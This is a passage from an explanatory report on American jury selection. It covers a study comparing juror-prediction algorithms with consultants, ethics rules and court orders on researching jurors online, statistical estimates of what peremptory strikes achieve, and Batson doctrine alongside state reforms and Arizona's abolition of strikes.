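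The results also support asking about beliefs. Adding race and sex to the algorithms' data did not change their accuracy. Five questions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the forest's total importance score, which measures how much each answer helped it separate the two sides. They asked whether diversity initiatives unfairly advantage some groups, whether employers should consider race in hiring, whether saying "I don't see color" indicates bias, which side would have a harder time convincing the juror in a discrimination case, and whether people who sue companies mainly want money. The researchers classified the hiring question as demographic, but it asks for an opinion.

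The algorithms appear to have had more information than the consultants, although Murthy and colleagues say they won "under identical informational constraints." The algorithms had the verdicts of 273 people who had answered the same questions about the same case, and the published procedure does not indicate that the consultants saw them. A consultant who had surveyed the community would have had similar data. The fairest conclusion is that simple calculations from survey data beat professional judgment without such data. Both algorithms are more than twenty years old, so the result is also weak evidence about newer AI.

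Several features of the test probably made prediction easier than it is in court. Everyone read the same short written case, and verdicts in other cases may be harder to predict from a questionnaire. Leaving out people who chose neither side removed many of those who were hardest to classify. Mock jurors who answer privately online may also be franker than people questioned in front of a judge. But the consultants could not ask follow-up questions or watch anyone answer, which many of them would call the most important part of their work.

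When the researchers gave the forest a random half of the attitude questions, about eight of them, its average accuracy fell to 71.4 percent, barely above the consultants' score with the full set. They did not check whether errors fell more heavily on some racial or other groups, and they say that such a check should come before any use in court. An algorithm that is not given a juror's race may still sort jurors by race through opinions that correlate with it, and the Constitution limits strikes based on race.

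### Looking without making contact

Lawyers need no permission to survey a community or score jurors. Legal disputes concern how they gather information on the actual panel, and American ethics rules focus on contact with jurors.

The main guidance is the American Bar Association's *Lawyer Reviewing Jurors' Internet Presence* (2014), also called Formal Opinion 466, which applies the rule against private communication with jurors to online research. A lawyer may read whatever a juror has made public, which the association's ethics committee compared to driving down the juror's street. A lawyer may not ask for access to private pages, such as by sending a friend request, because that is like stopping the car and asking to look inside the house. The ban also covers investigators and consultants acting for the lawyer.

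The dispute is over websites that automatically tell a juror who has viewed their profile. The usual example is LinkedIn, the professional networking site. The committee decided that such a notice is a communication from the website, not the lawyer, much as if a neighbor had recognized the lawyer's car and told the juror. But it left judges free to set stricter limits.

Bar associations in New York disagree. The New York Law Journal's *Social Media and the Law of Unintended Juror Contact* (2026) warns that lawyers there should treat an automatic notice that they viewed a juror's profile as possible forbidden contact. It reasons that jurors who learn they are being researched may behave differently, whatever the lawyer intended. *Juror Contact in the Digital Age* (Thornley, 2026) replies that communication requires intent to convey information, which a lawyer reading a profile lacks. It also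 argues that hiding the research from jurors does little to keep them impartial. That may be true of most jurors, though a juror who resents the attention could hold it against one side.

Judge Orrick's *Standing Order Regarding Juror Questionnaires and Social Media Research* (2023), written for his own courtroom in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, bars any use of LinkedIn to research prospective jurors, even anonymously. It also bars watching a juror's home, workplace or neighborhood, however briefly. It would therefore prohibit driving down a juror's street, which the bar association gives as an example of innocent behavior.

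Judge Orrick enforced the order in *Contour IP Holding, LLC v. GoPro, Inc.* (2025), a patent case over action cameras. GoPro's law firm, Alston & Bird, hired a jury consultant, who hired an investigator. Nobody told the investigator about the order, and she looked up prospective jurors on LinkedIn. When the firm noticed, it gave her findings to the other side, kept them from its own lawyer who would question the panel, and told the judge. Orrick still fined the firm $10,000. He called the sum modest and acknowledged that he might be one of only a few judges who count automatic notices to jurors as contact.

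These rules do much more to keep jurors from noticing the research than to limit it. Faulkner calls this a system "where anything goes so long as jurors never find out." Orrick wrote that lawyers should not be "rummaging around in the lives of prospective jurors", but his order allows them to search public sources and paid databases built from them.

### The judge who objected to the research itself

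William Alsup, another judge on the same court, went further in 2016, when Oracle was suing Google for using its Java code. Both companies wanted the panel to fill in a two-page questionnaire. One then asked for an extra day to study the answers, and the other asked for two. Alsup eventually realized that the lawyers wanted the time to look up the jurors online.

In *Order re Internet and Social Media Searches of Jurors*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained his reasons for restricting lawyers' online research into jurors. Jurors who learned of the research might feel entitled to look up the lawyers and the case, which judges strictly forbid. He also thought jurors deserved privacy, and he did not accept that they had chosen to expose themselves through privacy settings that few of them fully understand.

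Alsup's remaining reason was that lawyers could use the research to tailor arguments to individual jurors. If a search showed that a juror's favorite book was *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a lawyer could build a copyright argument around the novel to win that juror's affection, and the judge, who would not have seen the research, could not tell what was going on. Alsup banned any argument or questioning that exploited what a search had revealed about a juror, whether or not the lawyer named the person. His order is one of the few from an American court to address targeted persuasion directly, and it treats using a profile to find bias as more acceptable than using it to shape an argument.

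Alsup hesitated to prohibit the searches because reporters and anyone else in the public seats could still look the jurors up. He offered the companies more time to question the panel if they agreed to do no online research on jurors until the trial ended. Otherwise, each side would have to tell the panel exactly what it planned to search, give people a few minutes to change their privacy settings, and keep a record of everything it viewed. Google had already offered to accept a ban on both sides, but Oracle had refused. After the order, Internet and Technology Law's *Google and Oracle Agree to Ban Internet Research on Jurors* reported that both had agreed to the ban.

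Other judges have mostly not followed him. Faulkner, writing in late 2025, knew of no court that had adopted the same disclosure rules or the ban on personal appeals. In a 2014 survey that Faulkner cites, about 26 percent of federal judges prohibited lawyers from using social media to investigate jurors. In a 2023 fraud case in New York, *United States v. Milton*, the judge let the defense research jurors online throughout the trial without having to disclose what it found.

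Some courts push lawyers toward more research. In 2010 Missouri's highest court ruled that lawyers must make reasonable efforts to check jurors' litigation history in the state's online database. Lawyers who don't may lose the right to complain after the verdict that a juror concealed a lawsuit. Other courts may fine lawyers for similar searches.

### AI tools and secret databases

No American court or bar association appears to have adopted a rule specifically on whether AI tools may scan jurors' online activity. The closest guidance is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 517, from July 2025, which deals with discriminatory strikes. According to the ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*, lawyers remain responsible for unlawful discrimination even when a consultant or software suggested the strike. Lawyers who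 rely on AI should do "sufficient due diligence to acquire a general understanding of the methodology," according to the opinion as quoted by the law firm McGuireWoods. That could be difficult if the vendor keeps its method secret. Faulkner objects that the opinion does not address whether software should compile such dossiers at all.

In the meantime, the ordinary contact rules apply. Software that only reads public pages stays within Opinion 466, even if it reads ten years of posts by everyone on the panel. A lawyer whose program sends a follow request breaks the rule, just as if the lawyer had sent it personally. A program that opens LinkedIn profiles could be acceptable under the national guidance and still get its user fined in Orrick's courtroom.

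Prosecutors can have access to records that commercial tools cannot reach. Biscobing reported in *Experts on MCAO's secret juror investigation* (September 2026) that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had secretly investigated jurors in a death penalty case, using detectives and a confidential FBI database. Experts told him the practice was "chilling" and might be illegal. Opinion 466 would not settle the matter, because it permits lawyers to view publicly available information and the FBI database is not public.

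## How far jury selection can change a verdict

The consultants tested by Murthy and colleagues classified about seven in ten jurors correctly, but even a good forecast may have little effect on the verdict. A lawyer has only a few strikes, someone new replaces each struck juror, the opposing lawyer strikes jurors too, and the evidence usually matters more than who is on the jury.

### What six strikes can do

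Let h be the share of the pool that is hostile to a lawyer's side, k the number of strikes the lawyer uses, and p the share of struck jurors who really are hostile. Twelve people drawn at random would include 12h hostile jurors on average. The strikes remove kp of them, and the k random replacements bring in kh new ones. The expected number of hostile jurors among the twelve is therefore:

12h − k(p − h)

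A lawyer who strikes at random has p equal to h, so the strikes change nothing on average. Each strike helps only by the amount p exceeds h.

Suppose a defense lawyer has six strikes to use against jurors who favor the plaintiff. In the wrongful-termination case that Murthy and colleagues used, 56.9 percent of the test jurors did. When the consultants marked a juror as favoring the plaintiff, they were right 72 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for the random forest algorithm.

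| Basis for the six strikes | p | Expected hostile jurors among twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.569 | 6.8 |
| Consultants | 0.720 | 5.9 |
| Random forest | 0.827 | 5.3 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1.000 | 4.2 |

The consultants' advice would remove about one hostile juror, and the algorithm's about one and a half. Even a lawyer with perfect knowledge would still face four hostile jurors. Luck matters more than the consultants do, because the number of hostile jurors in a random twelve has a standard deviation of 1.7, nearly twice the average gain from the consultants' advice. In a federal civil trial, where each side has three strikes, all the gains would be half as large. The algorithm's figure comes from an interested party, Ashwin Murthy, who according to the ABA Journal founded Jurypicks, a startup that looks for patterns in juror surveys.

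The example assumes that the plaintiff's lawyer strikes nobody and that neither side strikes a replacement, but real opponents do strike. Even when both sides have equal skill and equal numbers of strikes, one can gain more than the other. If the plaintiff's lawyer also used six strikes, on equally good advice, the average jury would have about 7.3 members who favored the plaintiff, more than if nobody had struck anyone. Jurors who favor the defense are a minority in this pool, so random strikes would hit them only 43 percent of the time, while strikes based on the consultants' advice would hit them 65 percent of the time. The advice therefore improves the plaintiff's accuracy by 22 percentage points over chance, compared with 15 for the defense.

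*Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (Diamond et al., 2009) examined 277 civil trials and found that each side's strikes were related to jurors' race or ethnicity, but that the opposing strikes left the overall makeup of the juries unchanged.

Strikes help a side most when its opponent has to guess about the jurors. Nick Kosiavelon, an insurance defense lawyer in Massachusetts, described such an imbalance to Rabb. Within an hour of seeing the list of potential jurors in a brain-injury case, his opponents from the national firm Morgan & Morgan had social media posts, property records and job details for each one, and they quickly decided whom to exclude. His account doesn't show whether they struck the right people.

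### Unknown replacements

The value of a strike also depends on what the lawyer knows about the struck juror's replacement. Ford (2010) writes in *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts* that in the most common American procedure, the lawyers question enough people to fill the jury box, strike some of them, and only then question the replacements. Ford repeats a columnist's story about a lawyer in a malpractice suit against a cardiologist. The lawyer struck a nurse and got a physician's husband, then struck him and got a cardiology student. The lawyer would then have preferred the nurse, but had no strikes left.

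Ford works out when a strike is worth the risk. With ten strikes per side and twelve seats to fill, the court will need at most 32 people. A lawyer should therefore strike only someone who seems to be among the worst ten of those 32, or roughly the bottom 31 percent of the population. The cutoff changes as seats fill and strikes run out. When two seats are open and each side has two strikes left, the cutoff is the bottom third.

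Other courts remove the gamble by letting the lawyers question everyone before they strike anyone. The formula still applies, but p should be higher because lawyers can save their strikes for the people who look worst. The 72 percent figure is an average over everyone the consultants marked as favoring the plaintiff, including people they may have been unsure about.

### How much the evidence matters

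The formula counts individuals' leanings, which may not determine the jury's verdict. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided 3,500 cases that went to juries. Devine and colleagues report that judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of them. Judges and jurors differ in training, age and background, so their agreement suggests that the evidence settles most cases, although two groups that both convicted most defendants would often agree by chance. A different jury might have decided differently in the other 22 percent, which is still a fair number of cases.

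### Struck jurors who watched the trials

Zeisel and the psychologist Shari Seidman Diamond came closest to observing what strikes do in real trials. In an experiment published in 1978, which Ford describes in detail, they assembled mock juries for twelve criminal trials in a federal court in Chicago. Half of the mock jurors were people the lawyers had struck, and half were chosen at random from people the lawyers had never questioned. They all sat through the trials and deliberated, and the researchers compared their first votes and verdicts with those of the real juries.

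Zeisel and Diamond scored each lawyer's strikes on a scale from −100, for striking the jurors most likely to vote for his own side, to +100, for striking those most likely to vote for the other side. Prosecutors averaged −0.5, no better than striking at random, while defense lawyers averaged +17.0. Ford calculates that luck alone would produce a defense average that far from zero about one time in ten, so even the defense lawyers' skill is uncertain.

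Individual lawyers' scores varied widely around the averages, from −61 to +62 for prosecutors and from −62 to +48 for defense lawyers. In two of the twelve trials, the two sides' strikes together cut the estimated probability of a guilty verdict, by 30 percent in one and 72 percent in the other. Both trials ended in acquittals that the judge considered without merit. In one of them, a jury chosen without strikes would have started at 8 to 4 for conviction, but the real jury started at 8 to 4 for acquittal.

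Skill alone is unlikely to explain a change of four jurors. If two-thirds of the pool favored conviction and the defense had the usual ten strikes of a federal felony trial, even perfect strikes would reduce the number of hostile jurors by only 3.3 on average. The prosecutor's mistakes, or luck with the replacements, probably contributed. The experiment therefore suggests that strikes can change a verdict without the lawyers knowing in which direction. However, it covered only twelve trials, and the mock jurors knew their votes would not send anyone to prison.

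A later study by Michael Finkelstein and Bruce Levin helps explain the low scores. They looked at 16 federal criminal trials in New York in which both sides submitted their strikes at the same time. Prosecutors and defense lawyers want opposite things, so they should almost never strike the same person, yet they often did. According to Ford, Finkelstein and Levin concluded that nearly all the strikes were guesses.

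These results also bear on the usual defense of strikes, that each side removes the jurors most biased against it and leaves a fair middle. Moro and Van der Linden (2021), in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*, show mathematically how that could work. In their model, strikes remove extreme jurors more reliably when the lawyers see the whole panel first. Additional strikes remove more extreme jurors but leave fewer jurors from minority groups. But the model assumes that both sides know each juror's probability of voting to convict, and lawyers who score close to zero don't know it.

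### Scientific selection against a lawyer's instinct

Zeisel and Diamond measured lawyers' own judgment, and scientific methods might do better. Horowitz (*Juror Selection*, 1980) tested this with 69 evening students at the University of Toledo as jurors and 48 law students as defense lawyers. He trained some of the law students to select jurors by intuition and others by a systematic, statistical method. He then randomly assigned each law student to one of four criminal cases. The law students read a summary of the evidence and questioned the jurors to find those most likely to acquit. The jurors heard the case on audiotape and decided individually.

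The systematic method worked better than intuition in cases where traits strongly predicted verdicts, but worse where the links were weak or absent. This is plausible because a lawyer who follows a weak statistical pattern may ignore useful things that a juror says. Over all four cases, the systematic method had no advantage. But each combination of method and case had only about six participants, and law students may have worse instincts than experienced trial lawyers.

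Twelve years after the Chicago experiment, Diamond (1990) reviewed the evidence again in an article also titled *Scientific Jury Selection*. Diamond credits the method with modest success and with making lawyers and clients more confident. Researchers had found no profile of a good juror for either side that held across cases, and they could not tell in advance in which cases the method would help. That is a serious problem for buyers, because Horowitz's results suggest that using the method in the wrong case can be worse than not using it.

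Two decades later, the position had hardly changed. In *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*, subtitled "still murky after 30 years," Lieberman (2011) concludes that the method may have some use but that flaws in the research prevent a clear answer. Murthy and colleagues have since shown that consultants' predictions can beat chance in one case, but their study does not follow any jury to a verdict.

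### Why no real trial has a control group

To measure a consultant's effect, a researcher would have to try the same case twice, once with a jury chosen on the consultant's advice and once with a jury chosen without it. Courts usually try a case only once, and a retrial wouldn't be an equal comparison because the witnesses have already testified and the lawyers have learned from the first trial.

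Comparing different trials is not much better, because clients hire consultants for large, difficult or notorious cases, whose results would differ from those of ordinary cases even if the advice were worthless. Consultants also do more than help select juries. In its $600 million win over AT&T, MCI used mock juries as well as scientific jury selection. *Why Lawyers Should Use Consultants to Help Convince Juries* (Williamson, 2002) reports that one mock jury heard a lawyer mention $100 million and awarded exactly that, while another heard no figure and awarded $900 million. At trial MCI's lawyers named no figure. That choice may have affected the size of the award more than the makeup of the jury did.

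A success rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. The maker of JuryQuest, a program introduced in 2005 that scores jurors on seven demographic traits, claimed that half of the criminal trials in which lawyers used it ended in acquittal. Ford notes that no independent study had checked the claim. Such a study would also have to establish how often the same lawyers would have won similar cases without the program.

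Random assignment could solve much of this problem without trying any case twice. A public defender's office could randomly choose which of several hundred trials get a consultant, then compare the verdicts. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Private clients who can afford a consultant have little reason to leave getting one to chance.

### Verdicts that depend on the draw

Courts assign prospective jurors to courtrooms at random, and economists have used this to compare similar trials with different jury pools. These studies do not test consultants, but they show how much a side could gain by changing who sits on the jury.

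The best known of these studies, *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010), examined two Florida counties with few black residents. Juries from all-white pools convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one black person, the gap disappeared, even if that person did not serve on the jury. One possible reason is that a prosecutor who uses a strike on a black member of the pool has one fewer to use on white members who favor the defense.

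Age also matters. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson studied more than 700 felony trials from the same counties in *The Role of Age in Jury Selection and Trial Outcomes*. They found that prosecutors tended to strike younger people and defense lawyers older ones. Both sides were apparently right, because older jury pools led to more convictions.

Other traits have large effects in some kinds of cases and none in others. A consultant who used sex to predict every verdict, for example, would often be wrong. *The Effect of Own-Gender Jurors on Conviction Rates* (Hoekstra and Street, 2021) found that in Florida, where juries for most crimes have six members, one more juror of the defendant's sex lowered the conviction rate on drug charges by 30 percentage points but had no effect on other charges. *A Jury of Her Peers* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson) compared more than 3,000 London cases from before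 and after women first served on juries there in 1921. The overall conviction rate barely changed, but convictions for sex offenses rose sharply.

Party seems to matter less. In *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, Foresta (2025) found that one additional political independent in a North Carolina jury pool lowered the conviction rate by 2.85 percentage points. The estimated effect of an additional Democrat was also a reduction, but it was not statistically significant.

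In some cases, juries in Harris County, Texas, decide the sentence as well as the verdict. Residents of mostly white and wealthy neighborhoods are overrepresented on these juries. *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences*, by Hjalmarsson, Bayer and Anwar, estimates that equal representation would halve the median sentence for black defendants.

All of these studies depend on traits that appear in court records, but lawyers learn other things during questioning. Kostyshak and Sukhatme (2025) measured these indirectly in *Down to the Last Strike*. They reasoned that a defense lawyer who uses every strike has probably drawn a worse pool than one who stops with a single strike left. In 567 Florida cases, the share of charges ending in conviction was about 12 percentage points higher when the defense lawyer used every strike than when one was left. The difference was 18 to 20 points for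 black defendants and a statistically insignificant 4 to 7 points for other defendants, but the sample was too small to establish that race changed the effect.

Lawyers may use more strikes when the case against their client is stronger, which could distort the result. Kostyshak and Sukhatme adjusted for the charges, the judge, the lawyers' experience and the types of evidence in the arrest records, and the result hardly changed. It changed more when they scored split verdicts differently. Among cases that reached a verdict, the effect became smaller and statistically insignificant when they counted any conviction as a loss for the defense.

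The effect also persisted after adjustment for the pool's race, sex, age, income and party. Lawyers were evidently reacting to something about the jurors that these traits did not capture. This is the most encouraging detail for consultants, because they offer to find what such traits miss. But the lawyers with bad pools had already used all their strikes, and their clients still did worse.

By contrast, *Are Juries Racially Discriminatory?* (Hoekstra, Oh and Tangvatcharapong, 2025) found no discrimination by grand jurors against people with distinctively black names. The study relied on the fact that grand jurors, who decide whether to charge someone, see the defendant's name but not the defendant. It estimated that racial bias explains at most 0.3 percent of the gap in felony convictions between black and white defendants. However, grand jurors do not decide guilt, and a name is a weaker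 signal of race than seeing the defendant in court for a week.

### What happened when Arizona ended strikes

Studies of jury pools show how the people who report for jury duty affect verdicts. Arizona provides evidence on the effect of peremptory strikes, because its supreme court abolished them for all trials starting in 2022.

Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, compared Maricopa County, where most Arizonans live, with New Mexico, which kept strikes. The gap between the conviction rates of Hispanic and other defendants fell by about 13 percentage points in Maricopa relative to New Mexico. Trials decided by a judge alone showed no such change, which makes a general shift in policing or charging a less likely cause. However, Halper and Kashner had no information on the jurors and inferred defendants' ethnicity from their surnames. They also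 had to assume the relative strength of the cases going to trial stayed the same.

*Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found more minority jurors after the change and no surge in convictions, mistrials or trial length. McMurdie was one of the two judges who had asked for the change, so he was not a neutral observer. Preliminary figures in the Equal Justice Initiative's *Jury Selection Changes in Arizona Lead to More Representative Juries* show a lower conviction rate in 2022 than in 2019, but the pandemic disrupted the courts between those years.

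Together, the Arizona findings suggest that strikes may affect which defendants juries convict more than they affect how many. The American Society of Trial Consultants' *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* opposes abolition and calls the arguments for it unsubstantiated. The society's members would lose business if other states followed Arizona in abolishing these challenges.

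### Close cases and high stakes

Consultants can accept most of this evidence and still defend their fees. Joel Lieberman and Bruce Sales conclude in a 2007 book that the facts of a case predict the verdict better than the jurors' characteristics do. But Giewat (2008), a consultant who reviewed the book, stresses that the facts are sometimes evenly balanced. In those cases, explaining even 1 to 10 percent of the variation in jurors' verdicts could be especially valuable.

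If a jury pool splits evenly between the two sides, a trait that half the people share and that explains 1 percent of the variation in their leanings would let a lawyer guess a juror's side correctly about 55 percent of the time. If the trait explained 10 percent, the lawyer would be right about 66 percent of the time. With six strikes and none by the other side, the lawyer would gain an average of 0.3 to 0.9 of a favorable juror. Removing one hostile juror would make no difference in a lopsided case, but it could matter when the jury must be unanimous, because a single holdout can prevent a verdict.

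Williamson, a lawyer skeptical of jury selection, supposes that a consultant charges $100,000 and has a 1 percent influence on the case. If that influence raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, the fee pays for itself only when at least $10 million is at stake. In a suit the size of MCI's, one point would be worth $6 million. Williamson thinks even 1 percent is probably too high for most cases, and no study has measured the true figure.

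*Stack and Sway*, the 2001 book by Neil and Dorit Kressel that Williamson reviews, lists twelve conditions that favor scientific jury selection. They include balanced evidence, a diverse jury pool, many strikes, ample time to question jurors, and an opponent who is not using the method. Few cases meet all twelve. In the 1997 murder trial of Louise Woodward, a British au pair in Massachusetts, the defense hired an expensive consultant and the prosecution hired none. The court restricted questioning so tightly that the consultant could offer little guidance. The jury convicted Woodward of second-degree murder, a verdict the judge later overturned.

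High stakes also make one of the Kressels' conditions less likely to be met, because a case large enough to justify a consultant's fee is usually large enough for the opponent to hire one too. Neither side can then safely do without a consultant, even if the two consultants' advice largely cancels out.

Some consultants would rather sell services other than jury selection. Giewat thinks lawyers may get more for their money from pretrial research than from help with picking a jury, and Williamson, a skeptic, agrees. Pretrial research can improve a lawyer's argument, and a better argument can reach all twelve jurors, including the hostile ones the lawyer has no strikes left to remove.

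## Grounds on which jurors may not be struck

American law forbids peremptory strikes on a few grounds, chiefly race and sex, whether or not those grounds help predict a verdict. Otherwise, a lawyer's reason for a strike does not have to be a good one. Joan Little's defense broke no rule by consulting an astrologer, and a lawyer may still strike a juror over a star sign, a haircut or a bad feeling.

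### The three steps of Batson

For much of the twentieth century, prosecutors could use strikes to keep black people off juries almost at will. In 1963, as McMurdie and colleagues recount, the Alabama Supreme Court remarked that black people were commonly called for trials but that lawyers always struck them. The U.S. Supreme Court let the conviction in that case stand.

It changed course in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). James Batson, a black man, had been on trial for burglary, and the prosecutor had struck all four black prospective jurors. By seven votes to two, the Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection bars prosecutors from striking jurors because of their race. It also gave trial judges a procedure for enforcing the ban, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026) restates in three steps:

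1. The lawyer who objects points to facts that suggest discrimination.
2. The lawyer who made the strike gives a race-neutral reason for it.
3. The objecting lawyer may argue that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one, and the judge decides.

At the last step, the objecting lawyer has to show that purposeful discrimination is more likely than not. *The Evolving Debate Over Batson's Procedures for Peremptory Challenges* (2020), published by the National Association of Attorneys General, lists evidence a judge may weigh, including how many jurors of each race the other lawyer struck, whether that lawyer questioned them differently, and that lawyer's record in past cases. The most telling evidence is often a comparison between jurors who were struck and jurors who were kept. If a prosecutor says he struck a black juror for having a brother in prison but kept a white juror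 who also had one, the reason looks false. The objecting lawyer doesn't need to show a pattern, because a single discriminatory strike violates the Constitution.

The Court soon extended the rule. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991) it allowed defendants to object even when the struck juror was of a different race. In *Edmonson v. Leesville Concrete* (1991) it applied the ban to private parties in civil suits, reasoning that they can remove a juror only with a judge's help. *Edmonson* is the extension that matters most to jury consultants, who earn much of their money from civil suits. *Georgia v. McCollum* (1992) extended the ban to strikes by criminal defendants, and *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994) extended it to strikes based on sex.

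### Forbidden even when accurate

In *J.E.B.*, Alabama sued a man to establish that he was a child's father and make him pay support. It used nine of its ten strikes on men, and an all-female jury found against him. Alabama argued that men might sympathize with the man and women with the mother.

The majority doubted that sex predicted much, but held that the strikes would have been unconstitutional even if the generalization had some statistical support. It called sex "an unconstitutional proxy for juror competence and impartiality." Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but conceded that sex sometimes affects how a juror sees a case. On her view, lawyers have to give up some useful information.

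Hoekstra and Street found that having jurors of the defendant's sex made drug convictions in Florida much less likely. A prosecutor who relied on this finding to strike women from a woman's drug trial would be breaking the law, even with better evidence than most lawyers have for their strikes.

The rule protects the juror as well as the parties. Apart from voting, jury service is the main way most citizens take part in government. A lawyer who strikes a woman because she is a woman counts her sex against her fitness to serve, before considering anything she has said. This harms her even if the lawyer was right about how she would vote, and even if striking her did not change the verdict.

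The rule disadvantages some of the people it was meant to help. In *McCollum*, Justice Clarence Thomas warned that black defendants would come to regret losing the power to strike white jurors because of their race. Research on all-white jury pools partly supports his warning. But race and sex are usually worse predictors than jurors' beliefs, which lawyers may still ask about.

### Why Batson is hard to enforce

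A lawyer can nearly always think of a neutral reason for a strike. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck one black man for his long, unkempt hair and goatee, and another for his facial hair. The Supreme Court held that a reason offered at the second step does not have to make sense. A judge may still reject a silly reason at the third step because it is hard to believe. But the *Final Report to the Supreme Court of California* (2022), by California's Jury Selection Work Group, explains that the judge is then deciding whether the lawyer is sincere, not whether the reason is sound. To uphold the objection, a judge may have to conclude that a lawyer who regularly appears in their courtroom has lied.

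Some reasons offered as race-neutral are closely tied to race. According to the ACLU of Mississippi, which supports the defendant's appeal, prosecutors in Willie Manning's 1994 death penalty trial struck black jurors for reading *Ebony* or *Jet*, magazines with mainly black readers, or for living in an "extremely bad neighborhood." In 1996 an Illinois appeals court called the whole *Batson* procedure a "charade." New Jersey Courts' *Batson Questioned; Peremptories Challenged* quotes this remark along with many similar complaints from judges.

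Other lawyers give an honest reason without noticing that race influenced it. Justice Thurgood Marshall raised both problems in *Batson* and argued that only ending peremptory challenges would solve them.

The figures collected by McMurdie and colleagues suggest that he was largely right. In 173 North Carolina death penalty trials held after *Batson*, prosecutors struck 52.6 percent of eligible black jurors and 25.7 percent of the others. Some of that gap could come from lawful reasons that apply more often to black jurors. Yet appeals courts seldom found a violation. By 2010 more than 100 defendants in Tennessee had raised *Batson* claims, and none had won a reversal. In Arizona, 4.4 percent of the claims raised on appeal succeeded.

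A successful claim can also take decades. In 2004 Terry Pitchford, a black 18-year-old, took part in a grocery store robbery in Grenada County, Mississippi, in which his accomplice killed the white owner. The county was about 40 percent black. At Pitchford's trial the prosecutor struck four of the five black prospective jurors, and a jury of eleven white people and one black person sentenced him to death. To explain the strikes, the prosecutor said that one person had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent crimes, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young, unmarried father.

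The trial judge called each reason race-neutral but never decided whether the reasons were genuine, and he cut off Pitchford's lawyer, who tried to return to the subject. Mississippi's highest court then held that Pitchford had given up the argument by failing to make it. On May 28, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this holding was unreasonable, because the judge had told the lawyer that the objection was already on the record. CBS News' *Supreme Court sides with Black death row inmate who alleged racial discrimination* reported that the ruling invalidated the conviction and that the state may try him again.

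The Court held only that a judge has to complete the third step of the test. It did not change the test or find that the prosecutor had discriminated. Denning (2026), in *Case Summary*, explains that the four dissenters thought Mississippi's courts had not departed from federal law clearly enough for a federal court to step in.

The same prosecutor and judge had handled the case of Curtis Flowers, whom Mississippi tried six times for the same murders. Over those trials, according to EJI's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row*, the prosecutor struck 41 of the 42 black prospective jurors he could have struck. The Supreme Court reversed Flowers's conviction in 2019, 23 years after the murders. A pattern this extreme is easy to recognize, but few prosecutors try one defendant six times, and a single trial rarely has enough strikes to show a pattern.

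### States that replaced the test

Several states no longer require judges to find that a lawyer discriminated on purpose before disallowing a strike. Washington was the first, in 2018, with a court rule called General Rule 37. When someone objects to a strike, the lawyer must give reasons for it, and the judge disallows it if an "objective observer" could view race or ethnicity as a factor. The rule defines this observer as someone who knows that unconscious and institutional biases have unfairly kept people off juries.

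The rule also lists reasons that judges must presume invalid, including having a close relationship with someone convicted of a crime, living in a high-crime neighborhood, and having a child outside marriage. A Washington judge would probably have presumed at least three of the four strikes in Pitchford's case invalid.

California, Connecticut and New Jersey later adopted their own versions, which McMurdie and colleagues compare.

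| Court system | What the judge must find to block a strike | Must it be deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | The stated reason is a pretext for discrimination | Yes |
| Washington | An objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor | No |
| California | A substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would view a protected trait as a factor | No |
| Connecticut | The strike legitimately raises the appearance that race or ethnicity was a factor | No |
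| New Jersey | A reasonable, fully informed person would believe the lawyer struck the juror over a protected trait | No |

Section 231.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure prohibits strikes based on gender identity, sexual orientation, national origin and religious affiliation, as well as race and sex. If the judge blocks a strike, the remedies range from seating the juror to declaring a mistrial. The legislature applied the law to criminal trials from January 2022 and to civil trials, which make up far more of the consultants' business, from January 1, 2026.

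New Jersey acted after *State v. Andujar* (2021), a murder case that New Jersey Courts' *A Guide to the New Jersey Judicial Conference on Jury Selection* (2021) describes. F.G., a black prospective juror from Newark, told the court that he had relatives in the police, friends accused of crimes, and two cousins who had been murdered. Prosecutors asked the judge to remove him for cause, partly because he used "all of the lingo" of the criminal justice system. The judge found him fair and refused. The prosecutors then ran a criminal history check on him alone, found a warrant from a municipal court, and had him removed.

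The state's highest court found no deliberate discrimination, but it threw out the conviction because unconscious bias had probably influenced the prosecutors. It also held that a lawyer who wants to look up a juror in a government database that the other side cannot access must give the judge a specific reason, get permission, and share the results. Such a rule would have barred prosecutors in Maricopa County from secretly searching an FBI database for information on jurors.

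These rules appear to remain in force, and *Litigation 2025* (Baehr and Gibbons, 2025) advises lawyers in Washington to be ready to justify any strike. Washington's appeals courts reversed only one ruling on a strike between 1995 and 2017, but at least eight in the first few years under the new rule. The increase shows that judges are enforcing the rule more strictly, but not that juries have become more representative. Critics quoted by McMurdie and colleagues expect lawyers to learn which reasons are on the list and offer others.

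### Arizona's abolition of strikes

Arizona considered a rule like Washington's but chose to abolish peremptory challenges instead, as Britain and Canada had done. Court figures from 2021 showed that white people's share of criminal juries was within 3 percent of their share of the population. According to KAWC's *Arizona Lawmakers Spark Controversy with Jury Selection Bill* (2025), black people were underrepresented by 16 percent, Hispanic people by 21 percent and Native Americans by 51 percent. Two appeals judges blamed peremptory challenges for these gaps and persuaded the state's supreme court to end them.

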